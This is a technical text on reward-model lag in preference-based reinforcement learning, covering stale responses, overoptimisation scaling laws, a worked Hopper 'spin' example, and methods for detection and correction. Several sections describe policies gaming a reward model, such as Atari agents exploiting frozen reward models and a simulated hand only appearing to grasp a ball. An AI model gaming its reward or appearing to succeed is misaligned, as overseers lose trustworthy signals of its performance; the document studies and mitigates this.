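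Even an answer to a new clip arrives slightly late, because the Atari policy makes about 29 updates in the four seconds a person takes to decide. This is negligible in a run of 625,000 updates, but the policy can get through a large part of the run while a clip waits overnight for a labeller. One precaution is to store the policy's step count with each clip and drop unanswered pairs beyond a certain age. Another is to pause policy training when too many steps have passed since the last label, which slows the run somewhat but keeps the reward model closer to current behaviour.

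Faults are hard to trace because one process can appear to work while it ruins another's training. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes spending a couple of months on runs that kept failing. He had normalized the game images for policy training but forgotten to do so for the reward model. The reward model still predicted preferences accurately, so he found the mistake only when he looked closely at the predicted rewards.

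He also overlooked a multithreading bug for several months because its only sign was a small drop in frames per second. The project took eight months instead of the three he had planned. He advises recording how fast each queue moves and how fast each database grows. These records also let designers check the actual label rate, which may be far from the rate they planned. When choosing a paper to reproduce, he recommends avoiding ones that need several parts working in coordination.

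### Stale responses in language-model training

A different delay occurs when some processors generate a language model's responses while others train it, even if the reward model never changes. Engineers separate the two jobs because both are slow and run best on different software. The policy has changed by the time a response reaches training, so the response comes from an older version. The response's staleness is the number of policy updates since that version.

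Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured how much the staleness of training responses matters. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts using a frozen reward model, and used a larger model in place of people to judge the results. To control staleness, they generated $N$ batches of responses at once from the policy, then updated it once on each batch. The first update used fresh responses, and the last used responses $N-1$ updates old.

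With PPO, results with $N=2$ were close to those with fresh responses, but they got worse as $N$ rose towards 64. Stale data mostly slowed PPO down. At a given distance from the original model, the policy won about as many comparisons as it did with fresh data, but it took longer to reach that distance. Online DPO, which samples two responses, ranks them with the reward model and trains on the pair, was least affected by stale data and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at $N=64$. Larger policies were also less affected, but using a larger reward model did not help.

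In the next experiment, training and generation ran at the same time, so the model trained on responses generated one update earlier. For a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, synchronous and asynchronous training both reached a win rate of 57.2% against human-written answers, but asynchronous training took 38% less time. On school mathematics problems, asynchronous training reduced the time from 218 minutes to 129 with almost the same accuracy.

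The best way to use spare capacity depends on whether generation or training is slower. If generation is slower, the idle training processors can make two or three updates on each batch. If training is slower, the idle generation processor can write four responses instead of two, and the policy trains on the best and the worst. Noukhovitch and colleagues got higher win rates or shorter runs from these changes, but the policy moved further from the original model.

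Later work deals with longer delays, mostly in training on reasoning problems. The experiments in *GAC* (2026) used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Ordinary GRPO lost accuracy at a staleness of 16 and collapsed at 32, while *GAC*'s method for controlling the gradients kept training stable at both levels. At a staleness of 16, one 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead tightens the limit on how far an update can push the policy from the version that wrote the response when that response is very stale. PPO and GRPO normally apply the same limit to all data.

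Short delays appear much less harmful. *DORA* (2026) analyzes 365,120 responses from training in which responses could be at most three updates old. Fresh responses solved 58.9% of problems and those one update old solved 55.6%, but most of this gap came from differences in problem difficulty. Harder problems need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the policy updates. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap nearly disappeared. This shows that slightly old responses are about as accurate as fresh ones, although training on them could still be less stable.

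The link between difficulty and delay also makes a simple age limit risky. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up while the policy writes a response from the staleness that builds up while the finished response waits for training. A filter on total age may discard mostly hard problems, because their answers take longest to write. The same division would be useful for preference queries, where a clip can wait first for a labeller and then for the reward model to train on the answer.

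Removing staleness does not reduce reward-model lag. Suppose a response is three updates old and the newest labels come from a policy 10,000 updates ago. Synchronous training would eliminate the three-update delay, but the reward model would still be scoring behaviour unlike what it was trained on.

### Collecting the data before any labels

All these timing problems come from interleaving the processes. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a theoretical case for running them in sequence. The algorithm first explores the environment without any reward, recording trajectories and learning how the environment responds to actions. People compare trajectories only after this exploration is finished. The algorithm then fits a reward to their answers and uses what it learned about the environment to find a good policy.

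Because no policy is training while people label, they can work at any speed and in parallel. The policy later trains on a single, fixed reward. The number of labels needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best possible policy grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many. This number depends on the complexity of the reward, but not on the complexity of the environment's dynamics. A complex environment may need more exploration, which is a good trade when simulated experience is easier to get than human labels.

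The proofs rely on strong assumptions. The true reward of a trajectory must be a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with both features and weights bounded, and runs must have a fixed length. People's answers must follow a set formula, such as Bradley–Terry, and exploration must be able to produce an accurate model of the environment.

If a person's opinion of Hopper depends only on its height, rotation and landing angle, people can reveal the three weights by comparing clumsy movements, as long as the movements vary in all three respects. Because of this assumption about features, the fitted reward can score a backflip correctly even if nobody has seen one. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network that takes in raw observations, since the scores of many networks match on every clumsy movement but differ on backflips.

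The theory doesn't contradict the 2017 result in which collecting every label at the start led to endless Pong rallies, because those labels covered an untrained policy's behaviour, without deliberate exploration, and the reward model was a neural network. Better exploration would address the first weakness but not the second. Designers who use a neural reward model can still do much of the labelling in a batch after exploration, provided they save some labels for behaviour that appears only once the policy has trained.

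## How a lagging reward model misleads the policy

A lagging reward model can steer the policy away from what people want even if it correctly predicts their choices on every clip they labelled. Further training can then raise predicted reward while lowering true reward.

### A worked example

Suppose a single number $x$ describes Hopper's behaviour, such as how fast it spins. People like faster spins until the landings start to suffer, so the true reward is

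$$r(x)=x-0.1x^2$$

This curve peaks at $x=5$, with a reward of 2.5, and falls back to zero by $x=10$. The reward model is a straight line, $\hat r(x)=wx$, so it can't reproduce that peak.

The policy starts at $x=2$, and people compare spins slightly slower and slightly faster than that, such as 1.5 and 2.5, whose true rewards are 1.275 and 1.875. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference of 0.6 means that people choose the faster spin 65% of the time. A linear reward model that predicts this has a slope of 0.6 and is very good for spins around 2.

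Each policy update moves $x$ by 0.5 in the direction in which the line rises, or leaves it unchanged if the line is flat. Each refit uses new comparisons around the current $x$ to set the line's slope to the true slope at that point, $1-0.2x$. The table shows how the result depends on the time between refits.

| Refits | Path of the policy | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 updates | From 2 to 5, where it stops | 1.2 | 0.9 |
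| Every 10 updates | From 2 to 7 on the first swing | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Never | From 2 to 10 after 16 updates | 4.8 | −1.6 |

With a refit every 2 updates, the slope falls to 0.4 at $x=3$, to 0.2 at $x=4$ and to zero at $x=5$, so the policy stops at the best spin.

With a refit every 10 updates, the policy goes past 5 and reaches 7 before the line changes. The new slope is −0.4, so the next 10 updates take the policy back to 2, where the slope is 0.6 again. The policy then swings between 2 and 7 for as long as training continues. During the last four updates of the first swing, the true reward falls from 2.5 to 2.1, but the predicted reward keeps rising at the same rate, so a chart of predicted reward would not show the decline.

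If the designers never refit the line, the policy reaches 10 after 16 updates. The true reward there is 0, which is worse than the 1.6 it started with.

A short lag does little harm in this example, because the lost reward grows with the square of the policy's distance from 5. With a refit every 4 updates, the policy swings between 4 and 6 and is never more than 0.1 below the best reward. How far the policy moves between refits matters more than how much time passes.

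### Why more of the old labels would not help

A million more comparisons around 2 would not fix the line's error at 7, because they would only confirm that the slope around 2 is 0.6. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes this point more generally.

Let $\pi^1$ be the policy that produced the labelled responses and $\pi^i$ the policy after some training. For a reward model with parameters $\theta$, let $\mathcal L_{\pi}(\theta)$ be the expected loss on pairs of responses from policy $\pi$. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest loss on the old policy's responses, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest loss on the current policy's. Then, by definition,

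$$\mathcal L_{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ)\;\ge\;\mathcal L_{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

More labels from the old policy bring the fitted reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$, but training the current policy requires $\theta^*$. This makes the estimate inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to $\theta^*$ however many of these labels it uses. The algorithm calculates the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy, from the fitted reward, so the gradient is wrong too. Training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and practice.

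When people compare spins of 6.5 and 7.5 in the spin example, the expected loss per label is 0.674 for the best line at that point and 0.797 for the old line. Giving each spin a 50% chance of being preferred would result in a loss of 0.693, so the old reward model is worse than guessing.

The argument requires that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true reward. The example meets this condition because a straight line can't match a curved reward. If the reward model could take the form $ax+bx^2$, unlimited labels around 2 would determine both $a$ and $b$, and the same function would also be the best fit at 7. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the condition holds for human preferences in general. It is also plausible in their language-model experiments, where a network of 8 billion parameters supplied the preferences and the fitted reward models had at most 2.8 billion.

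The inequality doesn't show how large the gap is. Ackermann and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap that does not shrink to zero as labels accumulate, but this doesn't prove that the gap itself is above zero. For a large and flexible network, the gap could be small.

A task small enough to plot illustrates the argument. The policy chooses two numbers between −1.5 and 1.5, the true reward has many peaks and valleys, and the reward model has a single hidden layer of four units. At first the reward model ranked the policy's choices accurately. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy fell, and the policy's true reward rose for a while and then declined. The old labels still contained useful information, since refitting to them with more weight on those that resembled current behaviour (importance weighting) let the policy get close to the best reward.

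### Scarce labels cause the same trouble

With a limited number of labels, a reward model can go wrong in the same way even if it is flexible enough to represent the true reward. Suppose the reward model in the spin example can fit a curve, and people compare 1.5 with 2 and 2 with 2.5. If the true reward were a straight line, people would prefer the faster spin equally often in both pairs. Because it curves, they prefer the faster spin 58.1% of the time in the slower pair and 56.8% in the faster pair. Detecting this difference with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) takes about 13,000 labels for each pair.

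With 700 labels, a straight line and a curve would fit about equally well, so which one the network learns would depend more on its starting weights and regularisation than on people's answers. The two fits agree at spins around 2 but would push the policy in opposite directions at 7. Comparing spins of 5 and 10 would quickly distinguish them, since people would choose 5 about 92% of the time. A few labels on behaviour the policy is about to reach can therefore be more useful than thousands on behaviour it no longer produces.

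Labels without mistakes make this problem worse. If people always chose the better spin, the faster one would win every comparison below 5, and no number of those labels would show where the peak is. When people do make mistakes, the only sign of a bend is that they choose the faster spin slightly less often as the speed increases. Many experiments in this field label clips with a program that never makes mistakes, so the labels record only which clip is better, not how much better it is.

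### Early labels and frozen reward models

In a 2017 Pong experiment by Christiano and colleagues, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. They explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Human error played no part, because a program supplied the 5,500 early labels.

The reward model had probably not learned to reward scoring. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so early clips show many lost points and few that the agent won. From labels on these clips, a reward model can learn that missing the ball is bad without learning that scoring is good. A policy that returns every ball forever then gets the highest reward this model can give. All of the labels were correct, and the policy did improve on losing every point, but its true reward then stalled because the reward model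 lagged behind.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues froze finished reward models and trained new agents against them from scratch. For each of nine Atari games, they used the reward model from their most successful run with the full schedule of 6,800 labels. The frozen reward model did not do significantly better than training both together in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. This happened even though avoiding the reward model's poor early versions should have made learning easier for the new agent.

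In these three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, because the new agents had found ways of playing that the reward model overrated. This probably happened because an agent starting again can explore differently and reach behaviour that the original agent never showed, so the labels don't cover it.

When the reward model kept learning, the agent exploited it in the same way, but only briefly. The game score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it appeared in the clips, and new labels lowered its predicted reward. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when the labels had stopped. A program supplied the labels for the frozen models, and the published reward curves show one run for each of the three games. Even so, the experiment suggests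 that a reward model that works for one agent may not reliably describe the task for another.

### Overoptimisation curves

The Atari results show that a fixed reward model can fail, but they don't show how far a policy can safely train against one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, which always labelled the response it scored higher as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then froze them. Because the gold model defined the true reward, rater error could not explain any of the results.

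They optimised against the frozen reward models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation, although the policy's weights don't change. For both methods, they measured how far the result was from the initial policy as $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gold score followed these formulas:

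$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The initial policy's score counts as zero. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains run out. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the best-of-$n$ formula gives the same curve as the spin example, with $d$ in place of $x$.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then found that it predicted results well for $n$ up to 60,000. They caution that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to $d=0$.

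Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, although the larger one gained less from training. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but did not measurably raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on the training settings.

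They explain the decline with the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the labelled data, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where extra length helps. The straight line in the spin example was wrong in the same way.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which train the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged the responses, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models also extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. A fixed set of labels and a policy that moves away from them are therefore enough to cause overoptimisation, even without a separate reward model.

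### How far a given number of labels reaches

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Above that, more labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Training for four passes over the same labels made no difference, but one pass over four times as many labels worked much better. The researchers found no simple formula relating the number of labels to the curve.

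Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. With $M$ labels and a limit of $K$ on the policy's divergence from its starting point, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

In a simple model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that stays within a divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however much information it has. The labels also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and the policy has no information about any others. It can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$, which on average is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the mean.

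A policy should therefore diverge from the starting policy by about $\log M$. If every labelled response is relevant, 3,000 labels support a divergence of about 8.7 and 300,000 support about 13.3. Collecting a hundred times as many labels on the starting policy's behaviour thus raises the limit on the gain by only about 24%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of labels from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached, with $n$ up to 8,192. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were error-free, and about 95% to 96% when noise reversed about a third of them. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain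 than the fact that it is slow.

The theory is pessimistic because it treats responses as independent, whereas a real reward model can learn from one response about similar ones. In the experiments, each additional batch of labels also brought new prompts, so the benefit of more labels can't be separated from the benefit of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so the policy's weights never changed. They leave policy training, human preferences and labels collected during training to future work. Their formula describes what a fixed set of labels can support and doesn't apply to a loop that collects new labels on the policy's responses as it changes.

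### Errors that fresh labels do not remove

The predicted and true rewards can also diverge for reasons unrelated to lag. Suppose raters in the spin example are impressed by speed and overvalue each unit of $x$ by 0.4, so they judge by $1.4x-0.1x^2$, which peaks at 7. With a refit every 2 updates, the policy moves steadily to 7 and stays there. The reward model is up to date and predicts the raters' answers well, but the true reward is 2.1 when it could be 2.5. More labels from these raters would make the estimate of the peak more precise without moving it toward the true optimum.

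In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Gao and colleagues cite it as an example of raters choosing what only appears to match their intention, and note that their own experiments can't capture this kind of error. A policy can also learn to cause such mistakes.

Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels failed in Montezuma's Revenge where a program's labels succeeded. This was partly because people penalised the character's death, which the game score does not, and partly because the game is very sensitive to wrong labels. The annotators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. Their answers created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration. A lack of fresh labels did not cause this, because labels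 arrived throughout training.

Fresh labels help distinguish a lagging reward model from one that has learned the raters' consistent mistakes. The raters' new answers contradict the lagging model's predictions but agree with the other model's, so detecting consistent mistakes requires a better-informed judge or an outside measure of success.

Random error in the reward model has a different effect again. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Behaviour with a high predicted reward will then owe part of its score to luck. The share of a predicted gain that is real is

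$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)},$$

where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ the noise. If the two vary equally, a predicted gain of 3 brings a true gain of 1.5 on average. This is disappointing, but the true reward still rises whenever the predicted reward does.

Noise of this kind therefore can't explain a curve that rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and most of the $\beta$ term, to behaviour outside the reward model's training data. They expect new rounds of labels to reduce this problem but not noise, which they associate with the $\alpha$ term. This is their interpretation of the fitted curves, which they did not test by collecting new labels.

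### When the reward model changes too fast

Frequent refits reduce the reward model's lag, but they can also mislead the policy, because each refit may rest on very few new answers. Suppose the policy is at 4 in the spin example, and people compare 3.5 with 4.5. The true difference in reward is 0.2, so they choose the faster spin 55% of the time. If the designers refit the line using only the latest nine answers, it will slope the wrong way in 38% of refits. With 99 answers, it will do so in about 16%. If the policy follows every refit, many of its updates will be responses to noise. Keeping older answers in the fit reduces the noise but makes the reward model slower to react.

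The reward can also change too fast for the critic, even if every refit is accurate. In the worked example, the policy reacted to a new line immediately. Suppose instead that the critic takes four updates to reflect each new slope, and the designers refit the line every two updates. When the policy reaches 5, the critic still reflects the upward slope from when the policy was at 3. The policy continues to 7, turns back, passes 5 again and reaches 3. It then keeps swinging between 3 and 7, although the reward model is never more than two updates old. The lag is now in the critic, so refitting more often would not remove it.

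Ackermann and colleagues found a result consistent with this when they varied the time between refits. They trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts and refitted the reward model every 100,000 responses or at shorter intervals. The longest interval produced the best final policy and a higher gold score at the same distance from the initial model. Shorter intervals helped only early in training. They suspect this is because they reset the critic at every refit. The critic's error stayed high for roughly the first 20,000 responses after each reset, so with a refit every 25,000 responses it would be inaccurate most of the time.

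This is weak evidence against frequent refits in general. Each setting had only one run, and a design that keeps its critic would lose less at each refit. The refits also only reweighted existing labels, so refitting often offered less benefit than it would in a loop where people keep answering queries.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues found that agents trained with frozen reward models were not clearly better than agents trained while the reward model was changing. This is some evidence that a changing reward is not a serious handicap in itself, and they concluded that training the policy and the reward model together is not inherently a problem. But their agents took many steps between batches of labels, so the result doesn't cover very frequent changes.

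How often the reward model needs refitting also depends on how fast the policy moves. If each update in the spin example moves $x$ by 0.1 instead of 0.5, refitting every 10 updates is enough for the policy to reach 5 and stay there. With the slow critic and a refit every 2 updates, the swings shrink to between 4.6 and 5.4. In both cases, the policy first reaches 5 after 30 updates instead of 6.

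## Detecting and correcting the lag

In the spin example, the formula for the true reward shows exactly when the policy passes its best spin. Real runs have no such formula, so designers must infer the lag from people's answers, the reward model's scores and the policy's behaviour. The most direct check is to ask people about the policy's current behaviour, which often takes only a few minutes.

### Accuracy on current behaviour

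To detect the lag, designers draw random pairs from the current policy's behaviour, ask people to compare them, and count how often the reward model predicted their choice. Old held-out labels can't replace this test because they cover only past behaviour. The pairs are random because those chosen for disagreement are unusually hard and would make the reward model look worse than it is.

An accuracy of 70% measured on 200 labels has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/200}$, or about 3 percentage points. A fall from 75% on old labels to 60% on fresh ones is therefore clear evidence of a problem, but a fall to 70% could be chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 2,100 labels. At four seconds per answer, 200 labels take 13 minutes to collect, and they can be added to the training data afterwards.

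A reward model's accuracy can fall even if the model hasn't got worse, because a policy's outputs often become closer in quality as it improves, which makes people's choices between them less predictable. In the spin example, even a perfect reward model would correctly predict 65% of answers around a spin of 2 but only 55% around 4. A better test compares accuracy with the reward model's confidence. If it gives its favoured option an average probability of 80% but is right 65% of the time, it is overconfident about current behaviour. If that average is 66% instead, accuracy is low because the pairs are close in quality.

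*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes this kind of measurement on a task with an answer key. A language-model judge rewarded a policy according to the estimated probability that its answer was correct, and the researchers compared these estimates with the truth for all 25,600 answers in a run. The judge's calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy never found answers that the judge overrated on average. Even with an accurate reward, the policy could learn almost nothing from 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, because all eight were right or all eight were wrong.

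A random sample can also miss rare behaviour. If 1% of responses exploit an error in the reward model, 200 pairs will contain about four such responses, too few to noticeably lower the model's measured accuracy. Training may soon make them common, because they score well. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking examples with unusually high reward but weak independent support. A simple way to start is to read the 20 highest-scoring responses.

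### Disagreement within an ensemble

If the designers have an ensemble, they can compare how much its members disagree about current behaviour with how much they disagree about labelled behaviour. This comparison takes no human time, so a program can record it throughout training. A sharp rise suggests that the policy has reached behaviour that the labels don't cover, and is a good reason to repeat the accuracy check early.

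The variance estimated for any single response is very noisy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an estimate from five networks has a relative error of about 71%. Averaging over many responses helps, but less than it would if a different set of networks scored each response.

Low disagreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because every network may make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each network's error into a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u$. For $J$ networks, the variance of the average score's error and the expected disagreement $D$ are

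$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

If five networks have a shared error variance of 1 and an independent error variance of 0.1, their disagreement is 0.08, but the error variance of their average is 1.02. Five networks with no shared error and an independent error variance of 1 disagree ten times as much, at 0.8, but the error variance of their average is 0.2.

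Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error can't be detected from the networks' scores alone. If the true quality of some response were 2 points lower and every network's error 2 points higher, the scores would be the same. Five straight lines fitted to comparisons around a spin of 2 would likewise all rate 7 above 5, and only an outside judgement can show that this is a mistake.

### Distance from the labelled behaviour

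For a language model, a program can also measure how far the policy has moved from the policy $\pi^1$ that produced the labels:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi^1(a\mid s)}\right]$$

Here $s$ is a prompt and $a$ is a response from the current policy $\pi$. If the current policy makes each token (piece of a word) 1.02 times as likely as before, the distance is about 2 for a 100-token response and 10 for a 500-token response. When labels come from several versions of the policy, the distance to the most recent version is usually the most informative. For robots, the probability the current policy gives to the actions in labelled clips serves a similar purpose.

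*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that rare responses with very large log-ratios can greatly increase the variance of the estimate. The distance also measures only how much behaviour has changed, not whether the reward model still scores it correctly.

The safe distance varies between reward models, so a limit that worked in one run is only a rough guide to another. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the true scores of policies trained on the first reward model became negative beyond a distance of about 200. After four rounds of new labels, policies at similar distances still had positive true scores.

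### Predicted reward against people's judgement

The policy is trained to maximise predicted reward, which can rise either because the policy is improving at the task or because it is exploiting an error in the reward model. Predicted reward can also change after a refit while behaviour stays the same, because preference labels don't fix the reward's zero point. Designers can compare two reward models by scoring the same stored responses with both.

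In a more useful test, people compare outputs from the current policy with outputs from a saved earlier version, using the same prompts, and the reward model predicts the result of each comparison. If it predicts that the current policy will win 73% of 200 comparisons but people choose it in only 52%, the difference is about six standard errors, and most of the predicted improvement isn't real.

Some measurements need fewer resources but are less independent. *Rufus-Air* (2026) tracked its language model's training reward, average response length and, every five steps, reward on a separate set of prompts. Separate prompts can reveal that a policy has learned tricks specific to its training prompts, but not an error that the reward model makes on both sets. Response length can expose one common exploit, but longer answers are sometimes better.

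A second reward model can give an earlier warning. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimising a policy for one reward model did not necessarily raise its score from another trained on the same data. If the policy's score rises on the first model but not on the second, the policy is probably exploiting something specific to the first. If both scores rise, it may still be exploiting an error that the models share.

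Averages can hide problems among the best-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* therefore puts predicted and true scores on a common scale and compares their whole distributions. The difference grew again as policies moved far from their starting point, even in later rounds. This comparison needs numerical true scores, so designers without a trusted larger model to provide them must rely on people's judgements of high-scoring examples.

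### New labels

Labelling the current policy's behaviour addresses the cause of the lag and takes mainly human time. It is most useful to label the responses that revealed the problem, along with some random pairs to keep the reward model accurate elsewhere.

Two recent methods update the reward model without collecting new human feedback. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model scores a group of the policy's latest responses, discards ambiguous ones, labels the rest good or bad, and trains on those labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that also receives the policy's internal activations and has a small trainable component to interpret them. Both methods aim to keep the reward model current as the policy changes, with much less computation than full retraining, but neither adds evidence about what people want. If a reward model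 confidently overrates a new kind of response, training on its own labels could strengthen the error.

### Slowing the policy

Smaller updates, a KL penalty and early stopping require no extra labels, but they give up some training progress. Smaller updates give people more time to answer, but if no new labels arrive, they only delay the failure. With the reward model frozen in the spin example, the policy reaches the worthless spin of 10 after 16 updates with steps of 0.5, and after 80 updates with steps of 0.1.

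A KL penalty reduces the reward for each response by how much likelier the policy now makes it:

$$r_{\text{train}}(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi^1(a\mid s)}$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi^1$. In the spin example, a penalty of $\beta(x-2)^2/2$ has the same effect. The frozen reward model has a slope of 0.6, so the policy stops at $x=2+0.6/\beta$. With $\beta=0.2$, it stops at the best spin, 5. With $\beta=0.1$, it continues to 8, where the true reward is 1.6, no better than at the start. With $\beta=0.6$, it stops at 3 and misses part of the available gain. The right penalty depends on the peak that the reward model has not learned, so designers can find it only by checking the true reward.

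As with the entropy bonus, the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores, so designers may need to adjust $\beta$ after a refit.

Early stopping depends on the same outside judgement. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty acted like early stopping but also left a larger gap between predicted and true reward, so they set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement-learning experiments. PPO's built-in restraint on changes between successive policies seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they did not know why.

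*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that more conservative offline training, which keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, can increase exploitation of the reward model once online training begins.

It is also better to stop training a policy too early than too late. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with a newer reward model, because they had lost much of the variety needed to find better responses. Saving the policy regularly lets designers return to a version from before the decline.

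### Conservative scoring

An ensemble can also change the reward itself by giving lower scores to behaviour on which its members disagree. This takes extra computing time and memory because several reward models must score every response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes an estimate of uncertainty that is meant to reduce both.

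Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance from the mean. Suppose five networks score two responses as follows, with $\lambda=0.5$:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 | 6, 6, 5, 5, −2 |
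| Mean | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Lowest score | 2.8 | −2.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.99 | −0.6 |

The mean favours B, although one network rates it very badly. Both conservative rules favour A.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels, each with different random starting weights for the final layer and a different order of the data. A reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the labels instead of people. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate or higher.

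With best-of-$n$ sampling up to $n=12{,}500$, neither conservative rule led to overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. For reward models with 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final true score over the average single model by about 30% when the labels had no noise and by about 75% when they did.

PPO was harder to protect from overoptimisation, which the conservative rules reduced but did not eliminate on their own. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to these rules prevented it with no notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced the final score. An ensemble can therefore let the policy learn more before it has to stop.

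The theory gives some help in choosing between the rules. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one formula for a cautious reward,

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average is over the possible values of the reward. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$, where $\sigma^2$ is their variance. The variance penalty can be too severe when the scores are far from normal. With $\lambda=1$, response B's score would be −5.2, below the lowest of its five scores. The full formula, with the equivalent $\beta=0.5$, gives −1.2.

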